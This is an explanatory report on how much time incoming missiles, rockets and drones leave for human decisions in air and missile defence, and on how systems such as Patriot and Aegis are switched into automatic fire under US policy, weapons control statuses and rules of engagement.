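# Speed of decision and human judgement in the use of force: how much time armed forces require, and when they let weapons fire automatically

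## What is being timed when armed forces speak of a decision to use force?

For most of military history, a person chose each target and fired each shot. Some weapons have been able to do both by themselves since at least 1980, when the US Navy began to deploy Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls the gun. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that when more threats are coming in than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that works faster than any human could.

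Armed forces usually give lack of time as the reason for having a mode in which weapons fire automatically, and they now give the same reason for automating much else, including the choice of what to attack. Assessing that reason requires comparing the time until impact with the time a person needs to think. To make the comparison, one must first specify which part of the process the person is supposed to do and when the timing starts and stops.

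### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target or one defined group of targets. Suppose a ship's radar detects an object low over the sea. The equipment then tracks the object, joining successive radar returns into a path with a speed and a heading. Next, the crew or the equipment identifies the object as a missile, an airliner or a flock of birds, and if it is a missile, determines whose it is. A person or a machine decides whether to engage it, and if so, the weapon fires. Afterwards the crew or the equipment assesses the result, and if the object is still coming, the sequence starts again from tracking. Soldiers often call the whole sequence the "kill chain".

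A person may act at any of these steps. Machines do most of the detecting and tracking, but an operator can point a sensor somewhere else or reject a false track. During identification, the operator can compare the track with known air traffic or try to contact the aircraft by radio. At the decision step, the operator gives or withholds the order to fire. Only some weapons allow an abort after firing. During assessment, the crew can hold back the next shot.

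Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon can perform much of this sequence without counting as autonomous. It may acquire, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target on the final approach, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select.

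"The human decision" can be a large task or a small one. An operator who must work out from radar returns what an object is, and then whether to shoot at it, is doing two of the steps. If software has already labelled the object hostile and put it at the top of a list, the operator may have little left to do but agree. The second task would take much less time, but its duration is a poor guide to how long the judgement ought to take. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons. They think the choice to strike is increasingly made there and not in the drone or missile.

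### Kinds of weapon, and the loop

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An autonomous weapon system is operator-supervised if the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", though the directive gives no number of seconds for this. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank.

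Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the current text has "operator" where the 2012 version had "human operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem to.

Outside the directive, people more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human "in the loop", a person must choose the target before the weapon attacks. With a human "on the loop", the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can step in once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the directive's categories, and they correspond closely enough to set out in a table.

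| Directive 3000.09 | Loop phrase | What the person does | The time that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or the specific group | Time to decide before firing |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Watches, and can stop the engagement | Time to intervene |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and sets its limits | None once the weapon is active |

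The loop vocabulary separates "on" from "out", but under the directive a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon. A navy that says its ship's gun has a human on the loop is therefore describing what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon.

The category also depends on how people choose to use the equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

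### Why US policy speaks of judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, says the omission is intentional. He argues that talk of a loop implies that someone watches the weapon continuously, which nobody does even with many ordinary guided missiles after launch. It also fails to distinguish the operator who fires from the commander who authorised the mission, though the two may be far apart.

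*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), an earlier United States submission to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, says the key issue is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgement in this sense covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

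Officials themselves misunderstand the policy. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons who believed that the policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. It did not, and defence against sudden attack was among the uses it treated most leniently. In June 2026 a Defense Department official still told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

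Horowitz has a stake in this, since he helped write the policy and wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, but his description of conventional missiles is fair. The policy's flexible wording sets no fixed time for human judgement, so judgement exercised one second before a shot and judgement exercised several hours before it may both count. Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine what level of judgement is appropriate. If that is right, a shortage of time makes human judgement difficult and also helps determine how much judgement the policy requires.

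The wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90. days. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so this report uses the 2023 definitions. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement into law. This would give the phrase more legal force but would not make it more precise.

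### Three different times

Arguments about speed tend to slide between three quantities.

The time available depends on the attack and the defender's equipment. It runs from detection to the last moment at which a response can still work, less the time the equipment needs. Human decision time is how long a person takes to understand the situation, judge it and act. The response time that a force would like is a goal, which armed forces usually express as sensor-to-shooter time, the interval between detecting a target and firing at it.

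A commuter wakes 20 minutes before her train leaves, and the walk to the station takes 12, so she has 8 minutes to get ready. She needs 10 to dress and pack, though she would like to do it in 5. She misses the train because she needs 2 more minutes than she has. The 5 minutes is a preference, and taking longer than that would not by itself make her late.

In symbols, let *T* be the time from detection to the last useful moment, *S* the system reaction time (what the equipment needs between detection and firing) and *H* the human decision time. The time available is *T* − *S*, and a person can decide on the shot only if

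*H* ≤ *T* − *S*.

If *n* missiles arrive together and one operator must deal with them one at a time, the condition becomes roughly *nH* ≤ *T* − *S*. The Phalanx operator may therefore switch modes because of the number of threats as much as their speed.

When a person decides, sensor-to-shooter time is *S* + *H*. Removing the person always shortens it, even if time was not short. A force that measures its progress by sensor-to-shooter time will therefore tend to count human deliberation as delay. The newest American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not published, seems to lean toward this view. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and their account, syndicated by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes its expectation that AI will reduce the "sensor to shooter cycle" and raise the tempo of operations. The doctrine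 also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems, though it warns elsewhere against relying on AI output without human oversight. Bondar and Mande similarly forecast that human operators will not be able to keep up with the pace of decisions in a war of unmanned systems, but they give no figure for that pace or for the pace a person could manage.

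### The argument from speed

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. An attack leaves the defender a certain time available.
2. A person needs longer than that to decide.
3. Failing to respond is unacceptable.
4. So the weapon should fire without waiting for a person.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Physics and engineering can establish how much time an attack leaves, which depends on the speed of the missile, the distance at which a sensor can detect it and the reaction time of the gun. Experiments on human performance can establish how long a person needs, which depends on the task, since recognising a shape on a screen is very different from working out a pilot's intentions. The claim that failing to respond is unacceptable rests partly on an estimate of what the attack would destroy and partly on a value judgement. That claim is stronger for a crew about to be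 hit than for a force that might lose sight of an enemy truck. When people mistake the response time they want for the time available, it is usually in weaker cases like the truck.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if letting the weapon fire is also better than the alternatives. That depends on how often the weapon would fire at the wrong thing, and what it would hit. Test results and the record of accidents are relevant to both questions, but speed is not.

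Human supervision, the usual reassurance about automatic fire, also takes time. To stop an automatic engagement, a supervisor has to understand the situation and have a working control or communications link. An attack that leaves too little time to decide to fire may well leave too little to decide to stop the weapon, though the supervisor may still be able to prevent a second mistaken engagement.

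### Deciding earlier

When there is too little time for a person to decide at the moment of firing, people can still decide beforehand. They decide whether to install the weapon, switch it on and put it in automatic mode, and they limit what it may shoot at, where and for how long. Diplomats at the United Nations talks have come to group such measures under three headings, which *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists as control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction during use. People can settle most of the first two before any threat appears.

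Horowitz relies heavily on this. With Phalanx, he finds human judgement both in the command that authorises the gun's use and in the operator's decision to switch it to automatic. He applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical missile that searches for its own target after launch, when it is out of radio contact and cannot be recalled. He argues that accountable people have made the decision, because a commander authorised the attack and an operator launched the missile.

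Deciding in advance can save time, but it changes what is being decided. An operator who decides at the time judges a particular object on a particular heading, whereas someone who sets the rules in advance judges a class of objects and must forecast the circumstances in which they will appear. The United States (2020) acknowledged this when it described weapons that engage specific targets the commander or operator "did not know of" at activation.

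A decision made early can also be out of date by the time the weapons arrive. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft had spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the brigade's decision covered each tank separately, wherever in the area it might now be hiding. This question arises because the facts changed during those 20 minutes and nobody looked again, not because the brigade had too little time to decide.

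## How much time does an incoming attack leave?

When a missile is aimed at a ship, the time available depends on the missile's speed, the distance at which it is detected, the defensive system's reaction time, how close the crew can let the missile come, and the interceptor's flight time. An interceptor that needs seven seconds to reach the meeting point must leave the ship seven seconds before the incoming missile gets there.

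Suppose the ship detects the missile at distance *D* and must hit it no closer than distance *I*. The missile flies at speed *v*, the interceptor at speed *u*, and *S* is again the system reaction time. Then

time available = (*D* − *I*)/*v* − *I*/*u* − *S*.

The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from the point of detection to the point of interception. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time gives the last useful moment to fire, and subtracting *S* leaves the time a person has to decide. If the result is negative, the ship cannot hit the missile at the required distance even if nobody deliberates.

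### A missile just above the waves

A radar cannot normally see past the curve of the earth, so many anti-ship missiles fly very low. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives 2 to 5 metres as the height of these "sea-skimmers". A radar can first see one at roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. Along a perfectly straight line the multiplier would be 3.57, according to OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator*. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, which raises it to 4.12.

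In this example, a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile is flying at 5 metres, so the radar horizon is about 27.6 km away. The ship must hit the missile at least 5 km out, the interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and the equipment needs 8 seconds. These values are illustrative and describe no particular ship.

A subsonic missile flying at 290 metres per second takes 78 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km mark. The interceptor's flight takes 7 of those seconds and the equipment takes 8, which leaves about 63 seconds for a decision. At 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, a missile covers the same distance in under 27 seconds, which leaves about 11 seconds for a decision. The second missile is about three times as fast but leaves less than a fifth of the decision time, because the equipment and the interceptor still take 15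 seconds.

Published figures are close to these. The US Navy trains against a target drone that flies at 2.6 times the speed of sound, 13 feet above the sea, according to NAVAIR's *GQM-163A Supersonic Sea Skimming Target (SSST)*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) reports that Rapier, a British air defence missile, takes 6 seconds from detection to launch. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time from first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute.

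The result depends heavily on the detection distance. The National Research Council's *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) says a ship has "only seconds to react" when its radar detects a supersonic missile at 12 nautical miles (22 km). With the other assumptions unchanged, the fast missile would leave about 5 seconds if detected at that distance and none if detected at 18 km.

A ship's radar usually can't detect a sea-skimming missile beyond the horizon, and a missile that reflects little radar energy may get closer before anyone detects it. Boord and Hoffman calculate in *Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook chapter, that doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power, because range grows only with the fourth root of power. By the same rule, a radar detects a missile that reflects a hundredth as much energy at about a third of the range. In certain weather conditions, radar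 waves follow the sea surface and reveal sea-skimming missiles tens of miles beyond the horizon, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank.

A sensor may also pick up an attack before the crew understands it. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* reconstructs the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, in which an Iraqi pilot's missile struck about two minutes after launch. The ship's lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact.

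### What each second costs

The 63 and 11 seconds are deadlines. If the illustrative ship instead fires as soon as its equipment is ready, it intercepts the slower missile about 18 km away and the faster one about 9 km away. Each second of deliberation brings the interception point closer to the ship, by about 200 metres for the slower missile and nearly 400 metres for the faster one.

Boord and Hoffman work through a similar case, in which a ship detects a missile about 56 km away and takes 10 seconds to react. If the missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound, they meet 26 km from the ship. They meet at 11 km if only the missile flies three times as fast, and at 39 km if only the interceptor does. These calculations don't allow any time for a person to decide.

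Distance matters because interceptors can miss. With enough room, a crew can fire, check the result and fire again if necessary, a method navies call "shoot-look-shoot". Suppose the crew in the example wants a second chance to hit the missile at 5 km and needs 2 seconds to see whether the first shot worked. The first interceptor must then meet the missile farther out, which cuts the decision time against the slower missile from 63 seconds to 50. Against the faster missile the plan is impossible, because the ship would have to fire almost 9 seconds before its equipment was ready.

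The National Research Council's 2001 study describes the same decline in general terms. With less time, a defender goes from firing, checking the result and firing again if needed ("shoot-look-shoot") to firing two shots without checking between them, then one shot, then none. According to the study, most missiles in 2001 still allowed a shot, but faster and stealthier ones were expected by 2020 to often leave no time to fire for a ship that relied on its own radar.

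A commander who fires early may therefore be trying to leave time for a second shot, even though the formula shows time left to think. How long the crew can wait depends on how many shots at the missile the commander insists on having.

### Several missiles at once

If eight subsonic missiles arrive together and one person deals with them one at a time, the 63 seconds become about 8 seconds per missile, less than a single supersonic missile leaves. Eight supersonic missiles leave about a second and a half each.

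The operator's time also depends on how the missiles are spaced. Boord and Hoffman distinguish stream raids, in which missiles follow one another along the same path, from raids in which they arrive simultaneously from different directions. If the eight slower missiles come 10 seconds apart, the deadline for the last falls 70 seconds after the deadline for the first, and the operator gets nearly 17 seconds for each. Boord and Hoffman consider simultaneous arrival from several directions the worst case for the defender's timeline.

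Dividing by eight assumes that one operator must make eight separate decisions. Two operators who split the work would have 16 seconds per missile. A crew that recognises the tracks as one raid could also make a single decision to engage the whole group and spend most of the 63 seconds on it. But one of the eight tracks might be something else, and a crew deciding about the whole group would have no reason to look at it separately.

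Removing the human decision may not be enough either. Boord and Hoffman's example allows 5 seconds between launches. At that rate, the illustrative ship could fire only three interceptors in the 11 seconds available against the faster missiles. Even with fully automatic fire, five of the eight missiles would pass the 5 km mark without an interceptor to meet them, because the delay comes from the launcher rather than the decision.

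### Detecting the attack earlier

Raising the radar adds more time than anything else in the formula. For a radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship, the horizon for the same sea-skimmer is about 235 km away. That leaves about 13 minutes for the slower missile and about 4 for the faster one. If eight of the slower missiles arrived together, the ship would still have more than a minute and a half for each.

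Those are upper limits, since nobody can detect a missile before its launch. In the National Research Council's 2006 example, the supersonic missile starts 50 miles (80 km) from the ship. An aircraft that detects it immediately would give the crew about 73 seconds, more than six times as long as the ship's own radar would. If the aircraft shares its data, the Council adds, the crew can launch an interceptor before the ship's radar detects the missile.

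Smaller changes add less time. A mast 10 metres taller adds about 14 seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster. Cutting the system reaction time from 8 seconds to 3 adds 5 seconds against either missile, which makes little difference for the slower one but increases the time for the faster one by almost half.

The rules commanders set for opening fire can also reduce the time available. In a scenario from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Whitely describes a group of amphibious ships at night in tense waters. Their aircraft carrier has stopped flight operations and gone to meet its supply ships, and the rules of engagement are so restrictive that they are "effectively collapsing the battlespace". Suppose the rules forbid the crew in this section's example to fire on an object more than 15 km away. The crew can study the track while it waits, but once it may fire,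 it has about 27 seconds against the slower missile and about 5 against the faster one, even if its equipment is already tracking the missile and ready to launch.

The time an attack leaves, which is the first premise of the argument from speed, therefore depends as much on the defender as on the attack. A crew can truthfully report that it had 11 seconds when its navy could have given it a minute by keeping an aircraft overhead. But aircraft are expensive, cannot stay up indefinitely and can be shot down, and the attacker can respond with faster or stealthier missiles. Once the missile is on its way, the crew has to work with the sensors and rules it already has. However, a government that argues for automatic weapons years before any attack should also consider what earlier warning would cost.

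### Rockets, drones and ballistic missiles

Armoured vehicles face the shortest times. Some carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket or missile and fires at it close to the vehicle to destroy or deflect it. SIPRI found 17 models that work this way. All of them carry out the whole sequence automatically, because the time is "far too short to allow human authorization or supervision". SIPRI reports, citing the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016), that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from within 10 metres.

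At an assumed 300 metres per second, a projectile covers 400 metres in 1.3 seconds and 10 metres in about three hundredths of a second, too fast for a person to decide on the shot. A guided missile fired from 4 km away would take about 13 seconds at that speed, so the claim that people have too little time to decide is strongest for ambushes at close range. Vehicle designers have to plan for those ambushes because the crew cannot know where the enemy will fire from.

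Mortar bombs and unguided rockets give more warning than people often assume. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at 45 degrees stays in the air for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is the range in metres and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A bomb fired from 4 km away takes about 29 seconds to land, and a steeper shot takes longer. If the radar finds the bomb after 3 seconds, the equipment needs another 8 seconds, and a gun must fire at least 3 seconds before impact, the crew has about 15 seconds left to decide. A rocket fired from 40 km away flies for about a minute and a half, which would leave about 75 seconds on the same assumptions. Crews seldom face only one projectile at a time. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, reduces the number they must deal with by predicting where each will land and working out whether it is worth intercepting. SIPRI describes this as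 standard for missile defences.

A slow drone can leave much more time than a missile, but only if the radar detects it far enough away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a propeller-driven attack drone, would leave the illustrative ship about 7 minutes if the radar saw it at the same horizon as the missiles. But small drones are hard to detect. If the radar first notices one at 8 km, the crew has about 45 seconds, less than for the subsonic missile. If twenty drones appear at the horizon together, the crew has about 22 seconds for each. Real attacks can also be spread out. Task & Purpose describes twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, fired over 10 hours.

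The Houthis also fired anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb steeply and fall on their target. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the US naval commander in the region, told CBS in 2024 that these missiles hit about 75 seconds after launch and that a destroyer's captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide, Palestine Chronicle reported. After the destroyer USS Carney came home that May, its captain said, "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," according to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*.

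These are among the few decision times that serving officers have stated publicly, but they are less precise than they sound. Cooper seems to have meant the time a captain has, while the Carney's captain may have meant the time his crew took. Neither explained what happens in the rest of the 75 seconds, though detection and the interceptor's flight presumably take up much of it. Seventy-five seconds is also short for a ballistic missile. The National Research Council's 2001 study gives 2 to 20 minutes of flight after the engines burn out for missiles with ranges of 100 to 3,500 km. The shorter time suggests launches from close to the shipping lanes or on a flat path.

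With those longer-range missiles, the choice of interceptor largely determines how much time the defender has. A defence that can act only after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere has the last 10 to 40 seconds of the flight. One that tries to hit the missile while its engines are still burning must act on a timeline similar to that for low-flying cruise missiles, according to the National Research Council's 2006 study. A defender whose sensors and interceptors can reach into space has more time, because it can act during the long middle part of the flight.

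Altitude matters even more to the time available against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If one skimmed the sea at 1,700 metres per second, the illustrative ship would be about 2 seconds short even if nobody spent any time deciding. At an altitude of 30 km, the same weapon would come over the horizon more than 700 km away, and the radar's power would limit the detection range. Detection at 200 km would leave about 100 seconds to decide. The formula assumes an interceptor that can hit such a target, which is a separate problem.

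Intercontinental ballistic missiles take about half an hour to arrive. That is long enough for the United States to keep the option of launching its own missiles before the incoming ones land. NTI's *New Interactive* explains this option, called "launch under attack".

The table separates flight time from the time left for a decision. Figures marked "calculated" use the assumptions above and would change with different equipment.

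| Attack | Flight time | Time left for a decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank projectile fired from 10 to 400 m | 0.03 to 1.3 seconds | None | Calculated |
| Hypersonic missile skimming the sea | 16 seconds from detection | None | Calculated |
| Mortar bomb from 4 km | 29 seconds | About 15 seconds | Calculated |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 33 seconds from detection | About 11 seconds | Calculated |
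| Anti-ship ballistic missile in the Red Sea | About 75 seconds | 9 to 15 seconds | Stated by a US commander |
| Rocket from 40 km | About 90 seconds | About 75 seconds | Calculated |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 95 seconds from detection | About 63 seconds | Calculated |
| Hypersonic missile at high altitude, detected at 200 km | About 2 minutes from detection | About 100 seconds | Calculated |
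| Slow drone, detected at the horizon | About 9 minutes from detection | About 7 minutes | Calculated |
| Ballistic missile with a range of 100 to 3,500 km | 2 to 20 minutes after the engines burn out | Depends on where the interceptor can reach it | Published estimate |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | Depends on when sensors confirm the attack | Commonly cited estimate |

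## How does a weapon change from firing on a person's order to firing automatically?

Usually somebody changes a setting that determines what the weapon does if nobody acts. The radar, computer and missiles stay the same. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives one of the clearest public accounts, of Patriot, the US Army's mobile defence against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley is an army engineering psychologist who has followed the system for more than 35 years. He explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

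Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, and the Phalanx gun can also fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, but only "under defined conditions", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Switching to automatic fire takes a moment, but writing the conditions that determine what the weapon will then shoot at takes much longer.

### Where the automatic modes came from

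In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, traces automation in American air defence to the Japanese suicide attacks on ships off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. He writes that a computer network called SAGE began to direct the defence of the continental United States in the late 1950s. It turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one, and the operators gave the orders. Later SAGE could send updates to the weapons without a person in between. In 1956 the navy started work on a smaller version for its task forces.

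Anti-ship missiles then gave navies a reason to automate firing as well. In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles. The US Navy had begun an engineering programme against anti-ship missiles in 1964 and named it Aegis in 1969, according to Military Wiki's *Aegis Combat System*. The first trial version of the Aegis radar went to sea in 1973, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* describes sea trials of Phalanx in 1977.

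Work says that designers included automatic modes to cope with raids large enough to overwhelm the operators.

The US Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s, mainly to shoot down high-performance aircraft, and activated the first battalion in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Once a person had given Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer controlled the battle mostly on its own. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be little else to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly.

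Hawley says the army included Patriot's automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations. If he is right, the army did not base that choice on a calculation that crews lacked time to decide whether to fire at aircraft.

### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot crew works in a truck-mounted cabin. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar finds and tracks objects, then the crew and computer sort them into unknown, friendly and hostile. The computer also works out which hostile objects pose a threat, ranks them and shows the operators the result.

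The two modes differ only after this point. In automatic mode the operator can still override any decision to engage, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. Hawley adds that an operator can abort a missile in flight. But he considers the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence what the computer is doing short of stopping it.

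A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists the settings for identification (automatic or manual) separately from those for engagement (automatic or semi-automatic). If a person identifies the object and the computer handles the engagement, labeling the object hostile can amount to an order to fire.

When Patriot first entered service, the army told crews not to use its automatic mode. Hawley's early studies supported that caution because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The army then upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to control each step, though he doesn't say how many seconds they last. But he criticizes the army for concluding from that experience that it could trust automatic mode in general.

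After Patriot missile systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated mostly by itself and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The board recommended more operator control, SpaceNews reported.

During that war commanders had also improvised a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody made a launcher ready. This gave them a chance to check each target again. But with the batteries set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, the routine order "bring your launchers to ready" had the same effect as an order to fire. A US Navy jet was lost after an officer gave that order intending only to prepare.

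Afterwards the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. The current criteria for choosing automatic mode are not public. In 1997 the U.S. Army kept Patriot's classified capabilities and planning data in a separate secret manual.

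### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis combines a radar that can track more than 100 objects with computers that assign weapons to them. Its crews control much of this through "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, a U.S. Navy training text, describes as rules that define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions. A doctrine statement is closer to a line of a computer program than to doctrine in the usual military sense of guidance for people, and the crew can set its values for the situation.

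The U.S. Navy distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, its specification for ships' combat-system manuals, requires writers to describe what a ship can do in each mode. Broadly, in manual operation people choose the target and weapon and order the shot. In semi-automatic operation the computer does more of the preparation, but a person still gives the order. In automatic operation the weapon fires when a target matches a rule, without a person's order.

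The Ship Self-Defense System, which does a similar job on ships without Aegis, either recommends that operators engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself, according to the U.S. Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It can also respond automatically by jamming the incoming missile's radar or launching decoys. A captain worried about hitting the wrong aircraft might therefore want decoys to launch automatically but missiles to stay under manual control, if the ship's software allows separate settings.

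A ship's captain decides much of this in advance. *Battle Orders*, a slide from a U.S. Navy course for ship's officers, tells captains to cover the choice of equipment modes in their standing orders. The tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, and the slide also asks how much latitude the captain will give that officer to release them.

The crew must also take physical steps before the weapons can fire. In posture 3, the navy's most restrictive weapon posture, the crew removes the firing devices and the captain keeps them. This posture is meant for home port or for sailing in local waters off the United States, and leaving it may take several hours, according to the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 3*. Even in posture 1, the weapons cannot fire until operators move the system into a more "tactical" mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *Battle Group Operations*.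 A ship can therefore respond in seconds only if its captain has already decided, perhaps hours before, that an attack is likely enough to justify that readiness. The slides recommend choosing the posture according to the local threat, current intelligence and the ship's capabilities, but they give no number of seconds or missiles at which a ship should increase its readiness.

The crew can also switch back to human control. Work says both Aegis and Patriot can do this quickly, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The values in actual doctrine statements are secret because an attacker who knew them could fly just outside them.

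### Weapons free, tight and hold

Choosing a mode settles who or what starts the engagement. Air defence forces have a separate set of orders for what they may shoot at. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, sets one of three "weapons control statuses". The U.S. Army's December 2020 field manual on air and missile defence defines them as follows:

- Under *weapons hold*, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
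- Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at objects identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

"Weapons free" does not in itself permit a machine to fire automatically. A crew can be weapons free and still fire every shot by hand, or be weapons tight with the system in automatic mode. Combining the army's definitions with the two modes gives six cases.

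| Status | A person starts the engagement | The weapon starts the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a higher order | Only where self-defence or a higher order already covers the shot |
| Weapons tight | Against objects identified as hostile | Against objects labelled hostile, whether or not the label is right |
| Weapons free | Against anything not identified as friendly | Against anything that fits the preset rules and lacks a friendly identification |

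An aircraft with a broken transponder is most at risk in the bottom right-hand case. Under weapons tight, a person or a machine must identify the aircraft as hostile before the weapon can fire, whereas under weapons free the lack of a friendly identification may be enough to permit firing.

A commander can apply different statuses to different weapons, parts of the sky and types of aircraft. For example, they might set weapons free for ballistic missiles, weapons tight for aircraft near a port, and weapons hold along a corridor that friendly pilots use to fly home. When the army cannot positively identify an aircraft, it uses rules about place, altitude, heading, time and manoeuvre. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because few other objects fly such a path, and crews may generally treat them as hostile.

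The same manual defines the orders for stopping a shot. "Engage hold" prevents automatic engagement of one specified target while the system stays in automatic mode. The order exists only for Patriot and THAAD, an army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. It does not stop missiles already in flight, and crews use it mainly to avoid firing twice at one target. Under "hold fire", the crew must also stop missiles in flight from hitting the target, if it has the technical means.

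In the manual, "autonomous operations" means that a unit has lost all communication with higher headquarters and its commander now decides when to fire. The weapon may still need a person's order to fire during these operations.

### One rule and two tracks

Suppose the officers of the illustrative ship from the previous section expect an attack from the west. They write this rule, with values that describe no real system:

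> Unless an operator has blocked the engagement, launch one interceptor at any object that is within 30 km to the west, is flying below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres per second, is on a heading that would bring it within 2 km of the ship, has not answered a request for a friendly code, and has been tracked steadily by radar for 3 seconds.

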